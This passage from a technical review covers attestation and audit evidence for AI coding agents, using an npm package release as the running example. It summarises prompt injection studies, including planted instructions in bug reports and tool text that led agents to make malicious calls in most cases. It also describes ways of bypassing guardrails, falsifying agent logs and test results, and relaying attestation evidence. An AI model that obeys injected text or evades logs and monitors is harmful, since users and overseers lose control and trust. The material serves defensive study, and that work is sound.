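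1. At boot, AMD's hardware measures the monitor, and the monitor's virtual TPM measures the platform. The user sends a nonce and gets back an AMD report that commits to the nonce, the GPU's attestation and an encryption key. Attesting the platform takes 8.3 seconds.
2. When someone first uses an application, the platform hashes its components and stores the results. Attestation takes 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent.
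3. For each task, the platform hashes the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines them with the stored hashes. This adds about 0.2 seconds.

A registry could require particular values for the model and the agent while accepting any input. This is roughly what npm would need for a coding agent, because the agent gets different instructions every day.

Bodea and colleagues evaluated their prototype without trusted boot and without the design's isolation by privilege level, which they had not yet implemented. They estimate from a separate measurement that the isolation would slow agents by at most 0.03%. In end-to-end timings that also exclude hashing, each of an agent's turns took 5% to 20% less time than with one confidential VM per agent, but 36% more than in ordinary containers. These figures are useful for judging performance, but they don't show whether one agent can break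 into another.

Bodea and colleagues also used an automated prover to verify the attestation protocol, assuming that AMD's and Nvidia's attestation works correctly. Their threat model excludes physical and side-channel attacks. It also excludes attackers who take over the agent while it runs, because it assumes that a component keeps behaving according to its measurement after passing attestation.

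### The same checks without hardware

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a way to check several of the same things without special hardware, using a simulation of eight organisations whose agents handle one another's requests. Before an agent's model runs, a checker confirms that the model, the hash of the system prompt, and the module and function name of a search tool match the approved ones.

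With these checks, the share of attacks stopped rose from 0% to 100% for substituting a different model, from 27% to 100% for edited system prompts, and from 81% to 100% for poisoned tools.

However, this shows only that the comparisons work when the checker reports accurately. The whole federation ran in a single process, and the attestation checks were unsigned. Nguyen and Husain explain that a signature would add nothing because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement in their simulation. With npm, by contrast, an operator who can swap the model can also edit a checker on the same machine to report the approved values. The tool check looks weaker still, since altered code that kept its old names would presumably pass.

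Comparing the model and tool took 0.2 microseconds, while hashing weights takes many seconds. The agents' models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, whose weights are not public, so for those models the check can only have compared names or settings.

Nguyen and Husain's published results come from the simulation, but they have also released an installable package that works differently. With the package, the calling agent's host signs a report on the agent's model, tools and prompt, and the receiving organisation compares the report with an approved record. This detects unauthorised changes if the host is trustworthy, but a compromised host can sign a false report. For npm, such a report would provide about as much evidence as the agent's own signed log.

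One of their findings does apply more widely. In the substitution attack, GPT-3.5-Turbo replaced the approved model and did the job, so its behaviour didn't reveal the swap. Similarly, a maintainer can't tell from a sensible bug fix which model wrote it.

### When the right model does the wrong thing

Prompt injection works even when every hash matches and the hardware is sound. Suppose someone files a bug report with an instruction to add a line of code that sends users' passwords to a stranger. The model receives its own instructions and the bug report as one stream of text, and it may follow the instructions in both.

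Bodea and colleagues tested how often this sort of attack works by giving an agent running the open-weight model GPT OSS 120B a set of simulated tools and planting malicious instructions in the text it read. Across five types of attack, the agent made the malicious tool call in about 98% of cases. Omega's policies, which the orchestrator enforces outside the agent, blocked all of those calls. For one type of attack, the protection was asking the user to confirm the action.

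The researchers wrote each policy with the particular attack in mind, so the result shows that a suitable rule works, but not that an operator would have thought of it beforehand. The policies also only partly restored the agent's performance on the user's task. It made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal use, 71% with the planted text, and 81% with both the planted text and the policies.

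In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the checks on identity and configuration made almost no difference to prompt injection. Attacks failed 51% of the time without any defences and 52% of the time with all of them. The choice of model mattered far more. Two of the five models never resisted an attack and another resisted 93% of the time, so it is still useful to know which model ran.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes instead to attest whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. Its system, AEGIS, is for agents on supercomputers. For the package release, a constraint might allow the agent to edit the library's source files and upload one version, but not to contact unknown servers. This would stop some injected instructions, but not the password-stealing line, because the agent would be adding it to a file it is allowed to edit.

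### Proof that a safety filter ran

A guardrail is a program that inspects an agent's inputs, tool calls or outputs and blocks those that break its rules. Developers of public agents may be willing to name their guardrail but want to keep the rest of the agent secret. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures only the guardrail.

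A public wrapper program containing the guardrail starts in an AWS Nitro Enclave, and Amazon's system measures it. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover, and passes the agent's traffic through the guardrail. When a user asks for proof, the enclave signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's input and the reply. The user can compute the expected measurement from the public code.

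Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running as a chatbot on Telegram. In simulated tampering, verification detected all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the attestation and all 100 changes to the reply. The guardrail and the agent took 25% to 38% longer inside the enclave than outside it, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 per hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the enclave must hold the whole software environment in memory.

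Jin and colleagues conclude that nobody should advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes, and in the researchers' tests the content filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe material. The guardrail's code has to be public, so a malicious developer can search it for ways around the guardrail. The private agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper, for example by running its own commands inside the enclave, and bypass the guardrail entirely. The researchers suggest letting developers load only prompts and no executable code, but that would be difficult for a coding agent, which has to write and run code.

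The Telegram version has a further gap because the signed data include the reply but not the user's question. The reply did pass through the guardrail, but the developer could have obtained it by asking a different question.

### Models behind an outside API

None of the language models in that experiment ran inside the enclave. The agent called GPT-5.1 through an outside API. Llama Guard 3, which judged whether content was safe, ran behind OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. The attestation covers the code that made these calls, including the address it contacted and the model name it requested, but not the model that answered. Jin and colleagues let the verifier decide whether to trust the outside services.

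The coding agent in the npm example may well have the same structure, since developers usually have to call a closed model's provider to use the model. The agent can check the provider's web certificate, which prevents someone on the network from impersonating the provider. The registry can then conclude which company the agent called, which model it requested and what text it received. But the company could have run an older version, a quantised copy, or the requested model with extra instructions before the user's.

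The provider could close this gap by attesting its own servers, as Cohere does for Model Vault. The agent would check the provider's evidence before sending anything and include a hash of that evidence in its own report, much as a TDX quote can include a hash of the GPU's evidence. The registry would need reference values for the provider's software and weights, but these can be hashes, so the weights could stay secret.

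Providers have a financial reason to substitute models that cost less to run. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites silent substitutions that researchers have observed on commercial services. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), a provider can also send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which nobody could detect from a single reply. Customers usually see only a fixed interface and have to verify the model after the fact, without access to the provider's logs (*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, 2026).

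### Testing a model by its answers

Without the provider's cooperation, a customer can only compare the service's behaviour with that of the genuine model. Usually, the customer collects the genuine model's answers to a set of questions, puts the same questions to the service, and calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the one observed would be if the two models were the same. If that probability is below a threshold, such as 5%, the customer rejects the provider's claim to be running the genuine model.

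For agents, the evidence can be actions instead of text. *AgentProv* (2026) has a model choose between tools and uses the pattern of its choices as a fingerprint. It rejected the substitute in all 630 pairs of model versions it tested.

Honest providers can fail these tests too, because they change settings without changing the model. Lu and colleagues ran the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations and applied six published tests, including AgentProv. Every test produced a false accusation in at least one configuration, and three did so every time the provider had switched off the model's reasoning mode. Collecting more evidence makes this worse, because the tests get better at detecting real but legitimate differences. When Lu and colleagues used their own behavioural measures and compared against a single configuration, quadrupling the number of task batches raised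 the average false accusation rate from 23.7% to 37.0%.

Their solution is to agree on the permitted configurations in advance. The auditor collects reference behaviour for each one and rejects the claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, this reduced the false accusation rate from 68.6% to 1.4%. Across eight claimed models, their method had an average AUC above 0.99, while the existing tests averaged below 0.77. AUC is the probability that a test ranks a substituted service as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5.

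Lu and colleagues also found that some legitimate changes of settings altered the agent's behaviour more than replacing the model with a 4-bit copy or a slightly edited version. This is a good reason to include the settings in a hardware measurement too, since a hash of the weights alone would not detect those changes.

Partial substitution is harder to detect. In *API-TAIL*'s experiments, a comparison test that allowed for the same legitimate settings had zero power against a provider who substituted 10% of replies, given 200 requests. *API-TAIL* instead scores each reply separately:

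score = (surprisal of the reply − typical surprisal) ÷ standard deviation

Surprisal measures how improbable the text is under the claimed model, and the typical value comes from that model's own replies. A change of settings shifts the scores of all replies together, whereas a substitute model produces individual replies with unusual scores. The auditor needs to calculate the claimed model's probabilities, which is straightforward for a model with open weights but often impossible for a closed one.

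All these tests assess a service over many requests, so even a perfect test would give npm little evidence about the session that produced version 2.4.1.

### Re-execution and cryptographic proofs

Someone with the same weights can check a single reply by running the model again and comparing the results. This takes about as much computation as the original run. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains why the check often fails in practice. Rounding errors on a GPU depend on the software and on which other requests the GPU is processing at the same time, and one changed token can change every later one. Re-execution therefore needs a deterministic version of the computation, as well as an honest party who has the weights.

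Some schemes accept an approximate match. In TOPLOC, the provider supplies hashed features of the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer), and a verifier with the same model checks whether its own values are close enough. In SVIP, the provider returns a compressed form of the activations with the reply, and a small, separately trained model checks whether they fit the claimed model.

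A cryptographic proof of inference can show that an exact, committed set of weights produced a given reply from a given prompt. The verifier needs neither the weights nor trusted hardware. Until recently, such proofs were practical only for small models or for users willing to wait a long time. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens on 32 processor threads took 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, both old and tiny by current standards.

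*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a proving time of 388 seconds for an earlier system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B. The paper's own method commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Its proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM. Because the method checks only that path, it can miss tampering elsewhere in the computation.

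Solberg's system, Sable, proves the whole computation. Proving a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is 135 MiB, and checking it takes at least 19 seconds on one processor core.

Sable also requires the provider to serve a version of the model that uses only integer arithmetic. On a standard text, this version's most likely next token differs from the original model's about 14% of the time, so the proof covers a slightly different model from the one people have tested. The proofs also reveal some information about the weights. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the system currently suits only open-weight models.

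Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights secret. Solberg reports that it handles Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters) at about 111 tokens per second on one H100, with a proof of only 18.8 MB per request. By default, though, a proof checks only one token. FlashProve also doesn't verify random sampling or detect when the provider has cut a reply short.

Long requests are a problem for both systems. Anthropic measured FlashProve on 1,024 tokens at a time, and Sable's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens and takes 398 seconds. A coding agent that reads a few large source files can exceed both token counts in a single request.

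## Tying one action to the attested agent

Suppose npm's verifier has confirmed that the server is genuine and loaded the approved model and agent code. npm also has a log entry recording that the agent ran the tests, saw them pass and uploaded version 2.4.1. Nothing yet connects the log entry to the attestation report. The server's operator could send a valid report with a log entry from a different machine, or edit the entry and sign it again, and both would still pass their separate checks. Output binding connects them by putting a hash of the entry into the report that the hardware signs.

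### Putting the record into the signed report

In the draft specification *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (2026), which no IETF working group has adopted, Sokolov calls such an entry an action evidence package. The draft adds hashes of the exact mandate, request and outcome, so that nobody can replace any of them later.

A TPM quote has a signed field that ordinarily holds only the verifier's nonce. With output binding, it holds

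signed field = H(hash of the record ‖ nonce)

The toy hash is again the remainder after dividing by 997. If the record's hash is 318 and npm's nonce is 642, the field holds the remainder of 318642, which is 599. npm computes the same number from the record it received and the nonce it sent. If the operator changes "two tests failed" to "all tests passed" and the record's hash becomes 319, npm gets 602 and rejects the record. If the operator sends the old quote next week, when the nonce is 771, npm gets 728 and rejects the quote. The operator can't change the 599 in the quote without invalidating the TPM's signature.

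The technique is older than AI agents, and the report data field in a confidential VM's report can serve the same purpose. The hash has to go into the hardware's report, because if the record only mentions a report, anyone can write a different record that mentions the same one.

The TPM signs whatever hash it receives, so the binding is useful only if trustworthy software wrote the record. Sokolov notes that this requires measuring the recording software and linking its signing key to the measured state. The recorder should also take the test results directly from the test program, not from the model's account. The binding also doesn't show that the quote came from the machine connected to npm, so that needs a separate check.

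### Sokolov's experiment

Sokolov used output binding in the emulated-TPM experiment mentioned earlier, which ran on a single workstation. A simulated boot extended registers 0 to 3, with a stand-in for the model's measurement going into register 3. Sokolov wrote a synthetic action record, combined the hash of its outcome with a fresh nonce, and had the emulated TPM sign the result. A simple checker verified the signature, the nonce and the outcome's hash, and compared the registers with a saved good state.

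| Case | What the checker found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good state, fresh nonce | Everything matched | Attested |
| Different "model" value in register 3 | Valid signature, but the registers didn't match | Contested |
| Quote from the first case replayed under a new nonce | The nonce didn't match | Expired |
| Forged outcome presented with the quote from the first case | The outcome's hash didn't match | Rejected |

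All four results follow from the design, so the experiment mainly shows that existing tools can carry it out. It can't show that the evidence would withstand an attack on real hardware, because an emulator keeps its keys in ordinary software, where whoever controls the computer can copy them. The model measurement was an arbitrary hash, not the hash of a model file. The record was authorised by construction, so the experiment never tested the authorisation check. The checker also skipped much of a real verifier's work, such as tracing certificates back to a manufacturer.

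### The same evidence in a full verifier

In a follow-up, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026), Sokolov replaced the simple checker with Veraison, an open-source verifier, but still used an emulated TPM. This time the outcome's hash went into register 4 and the signed field held the nonce. Veraison accepted the good quote and rejected both a quote with a different outcome and one with a single altered byte. But it also accepted an old quote replayed in a new session.

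Veraison issues a nonce for each session, but its code for this type of TPM quote never compared that nonce with the one inside the quote. Its signed result repeats the session's nonce anyway, which makes it look as if Veraison checked the quote's freshness. Sokolov read the source code and found the same omission in Veraison's other TPM format, but the code for AMD SEV-SNP and two other platforms does make the comparison. Adding one line to expose the quote's nonce and a policy rule to compare it with the session's made Veraison reject the replayed quote. Sokolov reported the problem in June 2026. In July, a contributor submitted a change that exposes the nonce but leaves out the policy rule, so anyone who relies on these quotes should confirm that their own system compares the two nonces.

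The rejection of the altered outcome is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sokolov had told Veraison beforehand which register value the correct outcome would produce. npm can't do that, since it doesn't know the outcome before the agent acts. Sokolov's draft describes a workable version in which the verifier stores only the approved value of the register before the record goes in. When the record arrives, the verifier computes

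expected register = H(approved value ‖ hash of the record)

and uses the result to check the signed quote. The draft doesn't report a test of this procedure.

### A verdict in two parts

Sokolov proposes reporting the result as a pair. The authorisation part is Authorised, Unauthorised or Indeterminate, and comes from the action record and the registry's policy. The platform part is Attested, Contested or Expired, and comes from the verifier. This gives nine combinations, five of which are enough to show how npm might use them:

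| Verdict | Version 2.4.1 | What npm could do |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised, Attested | The maintainer's mandate covers the release, and the server matches its reference values | Accept it, subject to its other checks |
| Authorised, Contested | The mandate covers the release, but the server's model measurement is wrong | Hold the release |
| Authorised, Expired | The mandate covers the release, but the quote answers an old nonce | Ask for a new quote |
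| Unauthorised, Attested | The approved agent, misled by a bug report, tries to publish a release that the mandate excludes | Reject it |
| Indeterminate, Attested | The server is fine, but the record doesn't identify a mandate | Ask the maintainer |

A log alone would not reveal an Authorised and Contested case. The entry has the maintainer's approval, a list of passing tests and a valid signature, but the quote shows that the server loaded something else. The operator may have substituted a cheaper model or made a legitimate update without telling npm, and the quote doesn't distinguish between the two.

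A Contested result also weakens the authorisation part, because the software that wrote the record is in doubt. npm shouldn't rely on the entry about the tests, but it can still rely on a mandate that the maintainer signed on her own device, since the server's software couldn't forge her signature.

Authorisation can fail even when the platform is sound. If the operator uses one approval for two actions, the server still matches its reference values both times. Sokolov's draft therefore gives every action an identifier, and npm would have to keep a record of the identifiers it had already accepted.

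### What random sampling changes

A language model usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce a different bug fix each time. This doesn't affect output binding, because the quote ties whichever outcome was recorded to the state of the server.

When a model samples its output randomly, an auditor can't check the record by running the model again. The approved model might produce a different fix from the recorded prompt, and the difference would not be evidence of tampering. Sokolov explains that to make the output reproducible, the operator would have to measure the sampling settings and the starting state of the random number generator together with the model. Recording the generator's seed is enough only if the software resets the generator by a fixed algorithm.

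Even then, GPU rounding errors can change the output, because they depend on the order of additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends at 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101.

According to *DiFR* (2025), special GPU code can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware. A verifier with the same model, software and device can then run the model once and compare the results exactly. If the hardware or software differs, the verifier must compare the results statistically. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating tokens with the usual fast method and verifying them with the same model before releasing them, so that identical settings give identical output.

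For a package release, regenerating the bug fix is rarely worthwhile. The auditor would need every file and tool result that the model had read, and a match wouldn't show whether the fix is good. Anyone with the source code can rerun the tests on version 2.4.1 without the model.

### Linking the records in a chain

A release involves many actions, and deleting an awkward record can be as useful to a dishonest operator as forging one. Developers guard against this with a hash chain, in which every record includes the hash of the one before. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' tool calls, each row of the audit log has a hash of this form:

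row hash = H(previous row's hash ‖ row number ‖ contents)

A checker recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first row that doesn't fit. If someone deletes row 12, which records a failed test, the checker reports row 13 because it still contains row 12's hash instead of row 11's. *aiAuthZ* can erase old private data without breaking the chain, because the row hashes cover only a hash of that data.

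A hash chain does not protect against someone who rewrites all of it, since they can recompute every hash. They can also cut records off the end, or show one version to npm and another to an auditor. To detect this, someone outside the operator's control has to keep a copy of the latest hash, called the chain head.

In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes doing this automatically. In this design, which Ganesan has not yet built, a separate program holds the agent's keys and signs its requests to online services. The program adds a record to the chain each time it signs or refuses, and includes the current chain head in every signed request. npm would receive the chain head with the upload of version 2.4.1. If the operator later rewrote the history, the new chain would not contain the head that npm had saved. An administrator could still stop the program, but a signed heartbeat sent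 at regular intervals would reveal the interruption.

### Receipts from a transparency service

The operator can also register chain heads with a public log. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), the IETF's standard for such logs.

To register a statement such as "the chain head after this release was X", the operator first signs it. A transparency service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its registration policy, then adds the statement to an append-only log. The service returns a signed receipt proving that the statement is in the log, which npm can check without contacting the service. If the records are confidential, the operator can register only a hash.

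A receipt makes it hard to withdraw or replace a statement later, and the log is supposed to look the same to everyone, but neither makes the statement true. Birkholz and colleagues say that registration proves only who issued a statement, and that issuers can choose not to register some statements. The order of statements in the log may also differ from the order in which they were issued. npm could prevent some omissions by refusing any release that arrives without a receipt, but that wouldn't reveal a failed test that the operator never recorded.

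### Actions that never reach the signer

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrate missing records with an invented case. An agent's signed, hash-chained log contains three emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway's own log shows that four were sent from the agent's account. The fourth may have come from the agent or from a person using the same account. Zhao and colleagues also prove that nobody can use the operator's records alone to confirm that an agent always followed a rule, because an unrecorded violation would leave those records unchanged.

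Like the mail gateway, npm can compare the agent's log with the uploads it received and find any missing from the log. But editing a source file or running a test uses no credential and contacts no service, so npm has nothing to compare with the log. The signing program in Ganesan's design doesn't detect these actions either. The agent's own software can report them, and Ganesan would label such entries "runtime-reported" to warn readers that the evidence for them is weaker.

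In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a log's hash chain reveals false entries made by the software that writes the log. They modified the coding agent aider to write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. Logs can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, failed to record some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 ordinary runs with one vendor's model.

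Their remedy is a second log, written by a separate process that the agent's software can't alter. It records all traffic between the agent and the model, every program the agent starts and every file that changes. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

The second log can even catch a false test result. Dai and colleagues changed the output of failing tests to "passed" before it reached the model or the agent's log, so the traffic with the model contained the same false result. But the second log also had the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. An exit code doesn't show everything a program printed, though, so an altered final report can still go unnoticed.

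This arrangement relies on an honest operator, because whoever runs the second log could rewrite it. Dai and colleagues checked the second log against the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the test, and they matched byte for byte, but the provider has no copy of the file edits and test runs. To give npm reason to trust those entries, the operator could run the second log inside the attested VM, out of the agent's reach, and bind its chain head into the same report as the action record.

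## Making sure the evidence comes from the machine at the other end

Output binding ties a log entry to an attested server, but that server may not be the machine connected to npm. Suppose npm asks for attestation and issues a short-lived upload credential if the report passes. A dishonest operator could run a modified agent on an ordinary computer and keep one approved server somewhere else. The ordinary computer forwards npm's nonce to the approved server, receives a valid report and sends it to npm. The report and the encrypted connection are both valid, but they belong to different machines, and the modified agent gets the credential.

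This is a relay attack, in which an attacker passes off genuine evidence from one machine as evidence about another. It can also work in the opposite direction. If the coding agent sends private source code to a model provider that attests its servers, a relay could deliver the code to an attacker while the genuine servers supply the evidence.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a diversion attack, in which two machines run identical approved software and an attacker silently redirects the client's connection from the intended machine to the other. Both machines pass attestation because their measurements match. The harm depends on who controls the unintended machine.

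### The cuckoo attack on TPMs

This problem predates confidential VMs. Malware on a laptop can forward the owner's challenge to a TPM in a clean machine that the attacker controls. The owner receives a valid quote and concludes that the laptop is clean. Security researchers call this a cuckoo attack, because the attacker's TPM takes the place of the laptop's own. The usual defence is to get the public key of the laptop's TPM from another source, such as a record made when the company bought the laptop.

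Even when evidence comes from the right TPM, it also has to cover the machine's software state. GitLab's *GMS-2023-409* (2023) describes a flaw in Constellation, Edgeless Systems' product for running clusters of confidential machines. Constellation tied a connection's key to a TPM, but not to the software state in that TPM's registers. A privileged insider at the cloud provider could have initialised a new node, presented it as untouched, and so added a machine they controlled to a customer's cluster. Edgeless fixed this in version 2.5.2.

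### Attested TLS

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In the current version, TLS 1.3, the client first sends a random number and a key share, and the server replies with its own key share. Each side combines the other's share with its own secret number and gets the same result, which an eavesdropper can't compute. The server also sends a certificate and signs the exchange so far with the matching private key. Both sides then derive the keys that encrypt the data.

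In an example with small numbers, each side raises 5 to the power of its secret number, divides the result by 23 and sends the remainder. A client with the secret 9 sends 11, and a genuine server with the secret 3 sends 10. The client then raises 10 to the 9th power, the server raises 11 to the 3rd, and both divide by 23 to get the same remainder, 20, which is their shared value. If an attacker with the secret 13 answers in the server's place, the attacker sends 21 and shares the value 17 with the client.

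Attested TLS adds an attestation report to the TLS exchange. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes how Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in confidential VMs, did this during the handshake. The client sent a 64-byte nonce in its opening message. The server created a fresh key pair, put a hash of the public key and the nonce into the report data, and embedded the report in its certificate. The client checked the report and recomputed the hash before finishing the handshake.

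This is called intra-handshake attestation. It is convenient because the client knows the result by the time the connection is ready. Post-handshake attestation sets up an ordinary TLS connection first and then sends the evidence over it. That takes an extra exchange, and the client has to hold back anything confidential until the evidence passes verification.

### The ProVerif analysis

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined seven values that a server can put in its report data during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that models cryptography as ideal building blocks and searches for ways in which an attacker could combine messages to violate a stated property. The property here was

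client accepts evidence e with secret x, and server issued e with secret y ⇒ x = y

In the toy example, a relay violates this because the client holds 17 and the genuine server holds 20.

| Value in the report data | Named users | What a relay requires |
|---|---|---|
| The random number in the client's opening TLS message | Meta's Private Processing | Forwarding the number |
| A separate nonce for attestation | None | Forwarding the nonce |
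| A value derived from the client's opening message (the "early exporter") | None | Forwarding the message |
| The server's public key | None | The server's private key |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None | Forwarding the message and nonce |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium, Meta's updated specification | The server's private key |
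| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An early IETF draft | The server's private key |

The last column follows from what each value contains. An attacker between the two machines can forward any number the client sends. The public key is a better choice, because the attacker also needs the matching private key to sign the handshake with the client. An attacker who has that private key can obtain a fresh report from the genuine server, pass it to the client, and complete the handshake with their own key share.

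If the client also requires an ordinary web certificate for the service, the attacker has to get past that check. Cocos AI's client skipped the standard certificate check and relied on its own verification code because the attested certificates were often self-signed.

The analysis sets out three levels of binding. At level 1, the evidence is bound to the connection's shared secret. At level 2, it is bound to the key that protects the client's part of the handshake, and at level 3 to the key that encrypts the client's data. Each level implies the ones below it. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reported that none of the seven reached even level 1.

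Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the relay attack. One of the reviewers confirmed to Sardar that they hadn't used formal methods. Manual review did find the problems described earlier, which a model of the TLS messages would not include.

The models cover only the case where the TLS server attests itself, which fits an agent connecting to a model provider. When the agent uploads to npm, npm is the TLS server and the agent's machine is the client. The basic relay also works in that case, but the formal results don't automatically apply to it.

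### CVE-2026-33697

The researchers reported the flaw to Cocos AI's developers in October 2025. The developers acknowledged it in December and published an advisory in March 2026. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33697*, the flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, and an attacker needs the temporary private key that the server uses in the handshake.

vuln.today's *Cocos Ai CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists a severity of 7.5 out of 10, with local access, low privileges and high attack complexity. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) recorded no known exploitation as of 27 March, the day after publication.

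Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, compare the 7.5 score with lower scores for published attacks on the hardware, such as 5.3 for BadRAM, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for this. Against a design that includes the public key, an attacker may need a hardware attack just to get the private key. TEE.fail, a physical attack that extracts secrets, has no score, and Intel and AMD treat such attacks as out of scope.

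The tally of fourteen published vulnerability records also needs careful interpretation. Three describe the same Cocos AI flaw, and another concerns policies in Contrast that missed some substituted software images.

### How much must the attacker already hold?

Miladinovic and his co-authors, who develop Cocos AI, accept the finding. They write that their protocol's security depended on a single assumption, that the private key never leaves the confidential VM. They also point out that an attacker would have to both intercept the connection and break the VM's isolation, and that the server generated a new key for every connection.

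Sakurai goes further and treats the problem as one of physical access. Sakurai sets aside bugs in the customer's own program, which are outside a TEE's responsibility, and flaws in the TEE's trusted software, because attestation can detect known ones and unknown ones would defeat the TEE anyway. That leaves physical attacks, so the key should be safe if the machine is in a well-guarded building.

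Sardar and colleagues reply, in effect, that keys leak in other ways. An operator may supply the key from outside the VM, a bug may expose it, or poor random numbers in the VM may make it predictable. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return values that weren't random enough while signalling success, though they don't claim that it broke any attested TLS product.

Sakurai's exclusion of software bugs is hard to accept for a coding agent. The agent's VM runs compilers, tests and downloaded dependencies, and a bug in any of them could expose a key if that software shares memory or permissions with the program that holds the key. But an attacker who can read the key from a VM can often read the customer's data there too, in which case the relay gives them little more.

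Checking that the evidence comes from the machine at the other end adds much more when an attacker takes secrets from one machine and uses them against people trying to reach another. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) describes this case. Contrast accepted a valid report from any machine, as long as it showed the right software and firmware. An attacker could impersonate a Contrast service running elsewhere if they could intercept the network traffic and could forge reports or extract secrets on one TEE machine in their physical possession. The listing covers versions before 1.16.0, but Sardar and colleagues' September 2026 draft still describes both Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable.

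### Moving attestation after the handshake

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet first proposed a repair inside the handshake that reaches level 2 by adding a cryptographic value to the message in which the server signs the exchange. By July 2026 they described level 2 as insufficient. The key it covers encrypts only the client's last handshake message, when the client has not yet authenticated the server. The key for the client's data depends on the whole exchange up to the server's final message, and the server has to send its evidence before that message.

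Once the handshake has produced the data key, both sides can use TLS's exporter function to derive another value from the connection's secrets, and the server can include that value in its report data. In the toy example, the genuine server's report would then reflect the secret 20. The client, which shares 17 with the attacker, would reject it. A stolen certificate key no longer helps the attacker, because it doesn't let them learn 20 or make the genuine server compute 17.

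Sardar and colleagues also argue that attestation during the handshake adds unnecessary complexity, because a long-lived connection needs fresh attestation from time to time, and that has to happen after the handshake anyway.

The IETF's SEAT working group will produce a standard for attesting one or both ends of a TLS 1.3 connection, according to its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*. The group may define extensions, but it may not change existing TLS messages or the way TLS derives its keys. This appears to rule out Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet's original repair, which changes one of those messages.

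The group is considering proposals of both kinds. The post-handshake proposal carries evidence in Exported Authenticators, an existing mechanism for proving an identity over a TLS connection that is already open. Yaron Sheffer presented it, according to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT*. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes attesting during the handshake. A later version adds re-attestation afterwards, but Sardar and colleagues object that its handshake evidence still includes no shared secret.

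Sardar co-wrote the post-handshake proposal and so has a stake in the outcome. In the talk abstract *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar describes the proposal as still undergoing formal analysis. The case against the existing handshake designs is therefore stronger than the case for their replacement.

Vendors have started to move away from handshake attestation. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* describes a new design in version 0.9.0, in which TLS provides the secure channel and Exported Authenticators carry the evidence. Privasys retired its handshake attestation in September 2026, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) lists Privasys client libraries before version 0.5.0 as affected by a related flaw. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its proof of concept in July.

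In August, Cocos AI also published two advisories rated 9.1, higher than the original flaw. One concerned code that could accept AMD evidence with missing or empty report data, and no choice of binding value protects a client that accepts such evidence.

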